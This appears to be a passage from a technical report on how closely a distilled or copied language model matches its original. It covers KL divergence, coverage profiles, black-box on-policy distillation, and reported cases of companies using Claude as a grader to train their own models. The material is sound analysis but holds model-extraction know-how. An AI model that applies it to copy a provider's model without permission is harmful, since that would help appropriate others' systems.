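Training makes a token more probable if its grade is positive and less probable if it is negative. Averaged over the student's answers, the total grade is −KL(s‖p), so the student gets the best average by matching the teacher. Subtracting log s matters because a student rewarded only for a high log p would learn to give the single most probable answer every time.

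Here the aim is to imitate the teacher, not to measure quality, so the fact that a probable answer may be a bad one is a problem only if the teacher itself is bad. But the teacher has to score text it did not write, and commercial services report log-probabilities only for their own output, if at all. A hidden reasoning trace would also complicate the scoring. The ordinary method therefore suits teachers with open weights, or a company distilling its own model.

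A copier might use the copy as the teacher instead. Suppose the student gives "thermostats" a probability of 0.00001 after "Cats chase", and then writes it. The original's probability is 0.0001, so the correct grade is log 10, or +2.3. The copy's probability is 0.000001, so the grade from the copy is −2.3, and training would lower the student's probability, which is already too low.

The damage is limited if the student can match the copy. With the copy q as the teacher, the average total grade is −KL(s‖q), which is highest when the student s is identical to q. The student's total variation distance from the original p is then at most √(KL(p‖q)/2), the same bound as for the copy, so a small KL(p‖q) guarantees a good result for this purpose. But a copier who only wanted text could have used the copy directly, unless the student needs much less compute to run. A small student that cannot match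 the copy will keep writing answers that neither the copy nor the original would write, and the copy's grades on those answers may be wrong.

### When another model writes the answers

People usually use a reward score to judge answers from another source, such as a student in training or a rival chatbot. Let μ(y) be the probability that this source writes the answer y to a given prompt. A small KL(p‖q) limits the log errors d(y) on these answers only if μ(y) is never much larger than the original's probability of writing y.

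Suppose that μ(y)/p(y) is at most C for every answer. Then

average of |d| over μ's answers = Σ p(y) × [μ(y)/p(y)] × |d(y)| ≤ C × (average of |d| over p's answers).

The average on the right, which is the average size of an error on the original's texts, is at most KL + √(2 × KL). If the KL divergence is 0.01 nats for the whole answer and C = 10, the average error on μ's answers is at most about 1.5 nats. At β = 0.1, an error of that size changes a score by 0.15, which is small compared with the difference of 0.8 between A and B.

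A similar argument limits how often the copy reverses a ranking. If one answer leads by 8 nats or more, the copy can reverse the order only by understating the leader by at least 4 nats or overstating the other answer by at least 4. Among the original's own answers, understatements that large occur at most 0.33 percent of the time, and overstatements at most 0.02 percent. Both limits come from the inequality behind the sharper limit on understatements, since d + e^(−d) − 1 is at least about 3.02 when d is 4 or more and at least about 50 when d is −4 or less. For answers from μ, the limits are ten times as high and add up to 3.5 percent. Either answer in a pair could be the leader, so the copy reverses such a lead in at most about 7 percent of pairs.

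Whether this guarantee is useful depends on C, which equals 1 if the candidates are the original's own answers, sampled without truncation. If the service truncates at a threshold of 0.99, C is at most 2.7 for a 100-token answer. If the answers come from a different model, C can be enormous. For example, if every token in a single 500-token answer is 10 percent more probable under μ than under the original, C is at least 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰. The limit on the average error would then be about 10²⁰ nats, which is too large to be useful.

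Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it changes μ. Training moves the student towards answers that score well, including any that the copy overrates, which the original may almost never write. Rafailov and colleagues explain the KL penalty partly as a way to keep the student writing the kind of answers that the reward model scores accurately. Their penalty keeps the student close to the reference model, which was the source of the preference data. A student that starts from a different model would instead stay close to that model, whose writing could be far from the original's.

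### Asking for a verdict and other uses of samples

Someone with access to the original model can ask it which of two answers is better, or whether an answer meets a list of criteria, using only its text output. For a yes-or-no verdict, asking 100 times estimates the probability of "yes" with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Li and colleagues point out that a method that reads the probability of "yes" is a special case of their formula, with the question and the answer as the prompt and one word as the reply.

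On RM-Bench, asking a model with 7 billion parameters such questions gave a worse average result than using its logits, but a better result on the hardest pairs. Current commercial models are far more capable judges. Razin and colleagues also trained models to judge answers by the probability of "yes". These behaved like their explicit reward models, so rephrasing an answer misled them less than it misled the implicit reward models.

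The companies accused of copying Claude appear to have preferred this approach. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek's campaign of over 150,000 exchanges included tasks in which Claude graded answers against a rubric, serving as a reward model for reinforcement learning. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) adds that Zhipu used Claude to judge model outputs, to score and filter training data, and to grade the answers of another American company's model. Xiaomi, it reports, used Claude to judge the quality of some answers. None of this required Claude's log-probabilities, which Anthropic does not provide.

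Samples can also replace the teacher's probabilities in on-policy distillation. In the black-box form, as *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines it, the student still writes answers and gets feedback on them, but the feedback has to come from the teacher's text. In standard distillation from text alone, the student instead imitates a fixed collection of the teacher's answers.

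*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of this kind that trains two models against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The student uses the discriminator's score as its reward, so it learns to write answers that the discriminator mistakes for the teacher's. As the student improves, the discriminator keeps training on the student's latest answers. The method consistently did better than imitating a fixed collection of the teacher's answers. A student with 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, performed comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on a test that used GPT-4o to score replies to chatbot users' requests.

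In theory, the discriminator recovers the same quantity that the teacher's probabilities would give. If it has to pick out the teacher's answer from a pair, one from each model, the best possible score for an answer y is log p(y) − log s(y), up to a constant. This difference is the total grade from ordinary on-policy distillation. A real discriminator only approximates it, but unlike a copy trained on the original's replies, it also trains on the student's answers, which are the kind of text it has to score.

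Ye and colleagues measured the quality of the student's writing. Their test does not show whether the student's log-likelihoods match the teacher's, but the two sets of values don't need to match for this purpose.

Reinforcement learning may need millions of written verdicts, and the provider can close the account. A copier could prepare for this by training a copy on the original's verdicts. Each prompt then contains the answer to be judged, and the original writes only the verdict. Since the copier chooses the prompts, they can include the student's answers, however unlikely the original would have been to write them. If the copy's verdicts have an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the original's over such prompts, then by Pinsker's inequality the probability of a "yes" differs by at most 0.071 on average, regardless of the ratio between μ and p. This guarantee holds only for answers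 like those the original has judged, so a copier who kept training the student would need new verdicts as its answers changed.

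## Which standard of accuracy fits each use?

The right standard depends on who writes the scored texts and on what the user does with the scores. Most uses still work despite large errors of some kind. Only one standard is strict enough for all of them, and it is probably impossible to guarantee for a copied model.

### Standards that compare whole distributions

The KL divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)],

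is the average log error on the original's texts. If it is small, the copy rarely understates the probability of such a text by much, but any error is possible on texts the original almost never writes.

KL divergence gives a firmer guarantee about a single choice of token. Suppose the original's most likely next token leads the second most likely by a margin m in probability. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that the copy has the same most likely token if the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point is below m²/2. If the original answers a question with "yes" 99 percent of the time and "no" 1 percent, m is 0.98, and "yes" remains the copy's most likely answer at a divergence of up to 0.48 nats. If "mice" leads "birds" by 0.4 to 0.3, the limit is 0.005 nats.

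The reverse KL divergence averages over the copy's texts instead:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log[q(x)/p(x)].

A small reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p), means that the copy q seldom writes text that is much less probable under the original p than under the copy. The value can be small even when the copy leaves out some of what the original would write. If a copy gives zero probability to a tenth of the original's output and is otherwise accurate, its reverse KL divergence is only log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, while KL(p‖q) is infinite. Reverse KL therefore suits training a student model to write only what its teacher might write, but not scoring arbitrary text.

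Total variation distance,

½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

limits how well anyone can tell the copy's output from the original's by looking at one text, but it barely constrains the probability of any long text.

For long texts, one can get a more useful guarantee by limiting what the test may see. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025), a test receives the beginning of a text by the original, followed by k tokens from either the original or the copy. Averaged over starting points in a text of n tokens, its chance of answering "original" differs between the two cases by at most

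√(k × KL / 2n).

If the KL divergence between the original model and the stolen copy is 5 nats over 500 tokens, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between their predictions for a 10-token window, given the preceding text, to 0.22 on average. For the whole text the limit is 1.58, which is useless because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

Liu and Moitra's final guarantee is in total variation, but they need KL divergence for the intermediate steps of their sampler. The sampler repeatedly replaces a rough estimate of how a text continues with the nearest distribution of a permitted form. If "nearest" were measured in total variation, each replacement could double the error, so the error could grow exponentially over a long text. With KL divergence, a replacement never moves the estimate further from the true distribution, provided that the true distribution has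 the permitted form, so the errors only add up.

### Standards for the texts being scored

The mean log error on the test distribution μ is

average of |log p(x) − log q(x)| over texts x from μ.

A small value means that the copy scores those texts much as the original model does, at least on average. It doesn't guarantee accuracy on texts from another source, so a copy that passes on student essays could still fail on novels. The measure also counts constant errors, which often do no harm.

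*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) compares models similarly, by having them all score the same collection of text. It subtracts each model's own average from its token log-probabilities, which removes constant differences between models. Under some assumptions, the sum of squared differences between two models is then about twice the sum of their next-token KL divergences along those texts. KL divergence can therefore describe accuracy on essays too, if one measures it after the beginnings of essays instead of after text the original model wrote.

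Many uses only compare texts with each other. For two texts x and x′, the error in the difference between their scores is

[log q(x) − log q(x′)] − [log p(x) − log p(x′)].

When a user compares the log-probabilities of two texts, any error the texts share cancels. The copy that writes rubbish 99 percent of the time understates the log-probability of every sensible text by 4.61 nats, so it makes almost no error in the difference between two sensible texts. A copy ranks two texts correctly whenever its error in the difference is smaller than the true difference. An accurate difference is not enough when the user needs the probability itself, for example to decide whether a model would recite a passage at least 0.1 percent of the time.

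A pointwise guarantee is much stricter:

(1 − ε) p(x) ≤ q(x) ≤ (1 + ε) p(x) for every text x.

With ε at 0.1, no log error exceeds 0.105 nats, the KL divergence is at most 0.105 nats and the total variation distance is at most 0.05. The limit on log error applies to every text, whether essay, novel or gibberish. But if the errors on a 500-token text all had the same sign, they could average only 0.0002 nats per token. Some copies that would serve well also fail to meet the guarantee, including the one that writes rubbish.

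### Loss of test power

For a test, one can skip the probabilities and measure the result:

loss of power = (share of true cases caught with p) − (share caught with q),

with both tests set to the same false-alarm rate.

Very wrong probabilities can have no cost at all by this standard. *Error Exponents of Mismatched Likelihood Ratio Testing* (2020) considers a likelihood-ratio test that uses the wrong distributions, and finds that it can still achieve the best possible trade-off between the two kinds of error if those distributions are "tilted" versions of the true ones. To see why, suppose an investigator has to decide whether the original p or a rival p′ wrote a text, and has a copy q that lies halfway between them, with q(x) proportional to √(p(x) × p′(x)). Then

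log q(x) − log p′(x) = ½ [log p(x) − log p′(x)] + a constant.

Each score is half its correct value plus a constant, so the scores put texts in exactly the right order. The investigator only has to move the threshold. Something like this could happen if the copier started from the rival model and trained it part of the way towards the original, though real training would not follow the formula exactly.

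*Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2021) studies how much worse a test can perform, in the worst case, when the true distributions are within a small KL divergence of the ones it uses. In detection, one of the true distributions is human writing, so a small KL(p‖q) meets this condition for only one of the two distributions.

Loss of power is the most relevant standard for detectors, but it is also the least transferable. It changes with the rival, the reference model, the length of the texts and the people who wrote them, so measuring it in one case is little help in predicting it in another.

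### The coverage profile

KL divergence is the mean of the log ratio log[p(x)/q(x)]. The coverage profile, which Chen and colleagues propose as a refinement, describes how that ratio is distributed:

Cov_N = chance that p(x)/q(x) ≥ N, for a text x from the original.

In the toy example with texts A, B and C, only C has a ratio above 1, so Cov_N is 10 percent when N is above 1 and at most 10, and zero when N is above 10.

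Two copies with the same KL divergence can spread their errors very differently across texts. Suppose two copies both have a divergence of 5 nats on 500-token texts. If the first copy's log errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.2 nats, it understates the likelihood of 55 percent of texts by a factor of at least 100, but fewer than 0.1 percent by a factor of at least e¹⁵ (about 3 million). If the second copy's error is 50 nats on one text in ten and nearly zero on the rest, it understates the likelihood of 10 percent of texts by more than either factor.

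The sharper limit that KL divergence sets on understatements is a limit on this profile:

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e),

for N above e. Chen and colleagues show that this cannot be improved much in general. If the original does something rarely, and the copy does it N times more rarely still, the bound is almost exact.

The profile is the right standard for best-of-N sampling, in which one draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If one accepted each of the copy's answers with probability p(y)/(M × q(y)), for some fixed factor M, and rejected any answer for which this exceeds 1, the accepted answers would have the same distribution as the original's, apart from those that the copy understates more than M-fold. If Cov_M is at most one half, at least one draw in 2M would be accepted on average, so 2M × log(1/ε) draws would include an accepted answer with a probability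 of at least 1 − ε. The answer that best-of-N sampling keeps has at least as high a reward as that one. The acceptance step is only part of the argument, so best-of-N sampling doesn't require the original's probabilities.

With rewards between 0 and 1, M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best of 922 answers from the copy scores on average at most Cov₁₀₀ + 0.01 below a single answer from the original. Good coverage is also necessary. For any N, Chen and colleagues construct a reward for which best-of-N falls short by at least half of Cov₂N. This reward favors only the answers that the original is at least 2N times as likely to give as the copy.

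A calculation from KL divergence alone would give a far more pessimistic estimate. With a divergence of 5 nats, the estimate would be around e⁵⁰ draws to reduce the shortfall to about 0.1.

Their graph experiments show why KL divergence can grow with answer length when coverage does not. Small transformers learned to write a path through a network with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94 percent of the problems, only one path was valid. In 5 percent, half of the layers had a fork, and the correct branch depended on a rule too hard for the model to learn. The remaining 1 percent had several equally good paths.

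Suppose the model guesses at each fork in the hard problems. It understates the probability of the right path by a factor of 16 with 8 layers, which give four forks, and by a factor of 4,096 with 24 layers, which give twelve. The hard problems' contribution to the KL divergence is three times as large with 24 layers, but at N = 10 they account for 5 percent of the coverage profile at either depth.

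In another experiment, the KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage got worse. Ninety percent of the problems required one choice and 10 percent required the opposite, and the model could not tell the two kinds apart. In a simplified version, a model that gives both answers a probability of one half has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, and understates the probability of every correct answer twofold. A model that gives 0.9 to the answer to the common problems and 0.1 to the other has a divergence of 0.33 nats, but it understates the probability of the correct answer to the rarer problems tenfold. With ten draws per problem, the first model finds the correct answer 99.9 percent of the time and the second 96.5 percent. Choosing the model with the lower KL divergence therefore means choosing the worse one, even for a use that needs only samples.

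Coverage is also less sensitive to some errors that make the KL divergence infinite. If a copier's data never include a rare reply, and the copy gives it zero probability, Cov_N rises only by that reply's small probability under the original. For reasoning models, Chen and colleagues suggest a version that counts only the final answer, so a copy that reaches the same answers through differently worded reasoning would still do well.

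None of this helps with texts the original model almost never generates. Suppose the original has a one-in-a-million chance of generating a text from some set, and the copy understates the log-likelihood of every text in that set by 50 nats. These errors add at most one in a million to the copy's Cov_N, even though the set may contain every student essay.

### The weakest standard for each use

The table gives the least demanding standard that would let the copy stand in for the original in each use. The last row is a sampling use, for comparison.

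| Use | Who writes the scored texts | What must be right | Weakest sufficient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting machine-written text | People and various models | Separation between the two groups' scores | Small loss of test power |
| Attributing a text to one of several known models | The original or a rival | Gap between the original's and the rival's log-likelihoods | Low Cov_N, for an N smaller than the original's usual lead |
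| Checking a watermark with the key alone | Anyone | Nothing from the model | None |
| Checking a green-list watermark with key and model | Anyone | Total probability of the green tokens at each position | Small next-token total variation distance on those texts |
| Inferring training data | Authors who may or may not be in the data | Difference between suspected and comparable texts | Error in differences below the membership signal |
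| Finding memorised passages | Authors of known works | Rough probability of an exact continuation | Log error of a few nats on those passages |
| Ranking answers | Often another model | Difference between two answers' scores | Error in differences below the better answer's lead |
| Best-of-N sampling | The copy | Chance of drawing a good answer | Low Cov_N |

Attribution can use coverage because the investigator can limit false attributions even with an inaccurate copy. Suppose the rival wrote the text and the investigator can score it exactly with the rival's probabilities. The copy's probabilities sum to 1, so the chance that the copy gives the text at least N times the rival's probability is at most 1/N, however inaccurate the copy is. With a threshold of log 100, at most 1 percent of the rival's texts are wrongly attributed to the original. The investigator can still miss texts that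 the original wrote if the copy understates their probabilities, and the coverage profile counts these understatements. The limit on false attributions doesn't hold if a person may have written the text, since nobody can score it exactly with the probabilities of human writing.

No use in the table needs a pointwise guarantee. Canonne, Pote and Sarkar do assume one for their tests of whether a model wrote a whole set of programs. Their proof requires it, but the method may work with a weaker guarantee.

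### Matching the original or doing the task well

All of these standards measure closeness to the original, which is not always the goal. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguished three aims for someone who copies a classifier:

- Functional equivalence means that the copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input.
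- Fidelity is the chance that the two outputs are similar, for inputs from a chosen distribution and a chosen definition of "similar".
- Task accuracy is the chance that the copy's answer is correct.

Fidelity and accuracy conflict wherever the original model is wrong. If a chatbot calls 91 a prime number, a high-fidelity copy repeats the mistake, while a high-accuracy copy does not.

Their definition of fidelity fits the uses in the table well, because it leaves open which inputs matter and what counts as similar. Their own experiments measured only whether the two classifiers chose the same label. A copied language model can agree with the original on the most likely token at nearly every position and still have large errors in its log probabilities, because this test checks only which token ranks first. They note that membership inference benefits from a copy that reproduces the original's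 confidence as well as its answers.

People who use the model to rank answers usually want good judgments and don't care about reproducing the original model's mistakes. A teacher trying to detect machine-written essays likewise wants correct verdicts, whichever model produces them. Attribution and training-data inference need fidelity to the original model because they are used to learn about it.

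Even perfect fidelity does not guarantee that a probability will suit its use. A common method of anomaly detection, the task of finding inputs that do not belong with the usual ones, is to flag inputs with a low probability density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed that this method can fail even when the model's density matches the true density exactly.

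Their argument starts from the definition of density as probability per unit of space. Stretching the scale around a point therefore lowers its density without changing the object it represents. They prove that a reversible change of scale can give every point practically any density. A subtler change leaves the overall distribution exactly as it was but swaps the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one. In their example, an image consists almost entirely of near-black pixels with a few white ones. The white pixels look like the anomalies, but they have the same density as the black ones, which are spread over a thousand times as many shades. The method instead flags one particular dark grey.

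The proofs do not apply directly to text, which comes in discrete units and has probabilities instead of densities. Le Lan and Dinh point to a similar problem, that someone has to decide what counts as the same text. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.6 to saying that rain is likely, spread evenly over a thousand wordings, and 0.1 to the single reply "No". Each of those wordings has a probability of 0.0006, so "No" is far more probable than any of them. A perfect copy would reproduce these probabilities, and anyone who used it to rank answers by log-likelihood would pick the wrong one.

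They recommend comparing the density with that of an explicit background distribution, because a change of scale affects both equally and cancels in the ratio. The user then has to say what they expect the anomalies to look like. The better detectors of machine-written text similarly compare a text's log-likelihood with a reference, so the capybara astrophysicist example fools them less than it fools detectors that use the average log-likelihood alone.

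### Whether anyone can check

The provider of the original could check a copy most thoroughly, if it obtained one, but even the provider could not compute the KL divergence exactly. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the divergence is a sum over infinitely many possible texts, with no known shortcut for neural networks. The usual estimate averages the log errors on texts drawn from the original. If the true divergence is 5 nats and the errors have a standard deviation of 3.2, a thousand texts give a standard error of 0.1, which is good enough. For a very accurate copy, with a divergence of 0.01 nats, the standard deviation is about 0.14. An estimate from 100 texts would then be negative about a quarter of the time, although a KL divergence cannot be negative.

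Amini and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging the log error at each position in a sampled text over every token that could have appeared, weighted by the original's probabilities. The usual method uses only the token that did appear. Their estimate is still correct on average, and its variance is never larger. But their method requires both models' complete next-token distributions, and commercial services report probabilities for at most a few of the most likely tokens.

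A copier with only samples can put only loose limits on the divergence, because the average of −log q(x) equals the divergence plus the original's entropy, which is unknown. If one copy averages 505 nats and another 502, the first has a divergence of at least 3 nats, apart from sampling error. The two divergences might be 5 and 2 nats, or 103 and 100. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the same reasoning to estimate the entropy of a collection of text from the best of many models. The estimate is about 0.71 bits per byte. The true entropy can only be lower, so this method tends to understate every model's divergence.

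Samples can likewise prove that coverage is bad, but not that it is good. Suppose a second copy gives 8 percent of the original's texts at least 10,000 times the probability that the first copy does. The second copy can overstate the probability of at most 1 percent of the original's texts by 100-fold or more. The first copy must therefore understate the probability of at least 7 percent of them by 100-fold or more. Chen and colleagues use such comparisons to choose among candidates. For each model, they count how often each rival gives a text at least N times the probability that the model does, and they pick the model whose highest count is lowest. They prove that the chosen model's coverage is nearly as good as the best candidate's, at a somewhat larger N. If all the candidates share the same fault, the comparison does not reveal it.

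Nobody can check a pointwise guarantee by sampling, since too large an error on a single untested text would break it. Jagielski and colleagues prove that testing whether two neural networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even for someone who holds both sets of weights. They also describe two-layer networks, 15 units wide, whose output is zero on all but about one in a trillion possible inputs. A copier would need on the order of a trillion queries to find an input with a nonzero output.

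For some distributions, such as those generated by the OR-gate circuits of Kearns and colleagues, the correct probability is too hard to compute. The same may be true of a chatbot that reasons before it answers, so even its provider may be unable to compute the probability that an accurate copy should give an essay.

Liu and Moitra's method produces a provable copy, but that copy can be far from pointwise accurate. They estimate next-token probabilities by counting samples, so the errors are additive, and an error of 0.001 can reduce the estimate for a probability of 0.0001 to zero. To avoid zeros, they raise every estimate to a minimum of ε/(10 × O)², where O is the number of possible tokens and ε is the permitted error. With 50,000 tokens and ε at 0.01, the minimum is 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The estimated log-probability of a token with a true probability of 0.01 could then be about 26 nats too low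 without violating the guarantee.

Essays are easy to collect, but the copier can't compute the mean log error on them without the original's probabilities. The copier can only measure how well the copy predicts the essays. The model that predicts them best is the one closest to human writing, so a lower average −log q(x) is no evidence that the copy has moved closer to the original. The copier could test the method on an open-weight model by copying it with the same number of queries and comparing both models' scores on the same essays. Applying the measured error to the closed original would mean assuming that it is about as hard to copy.
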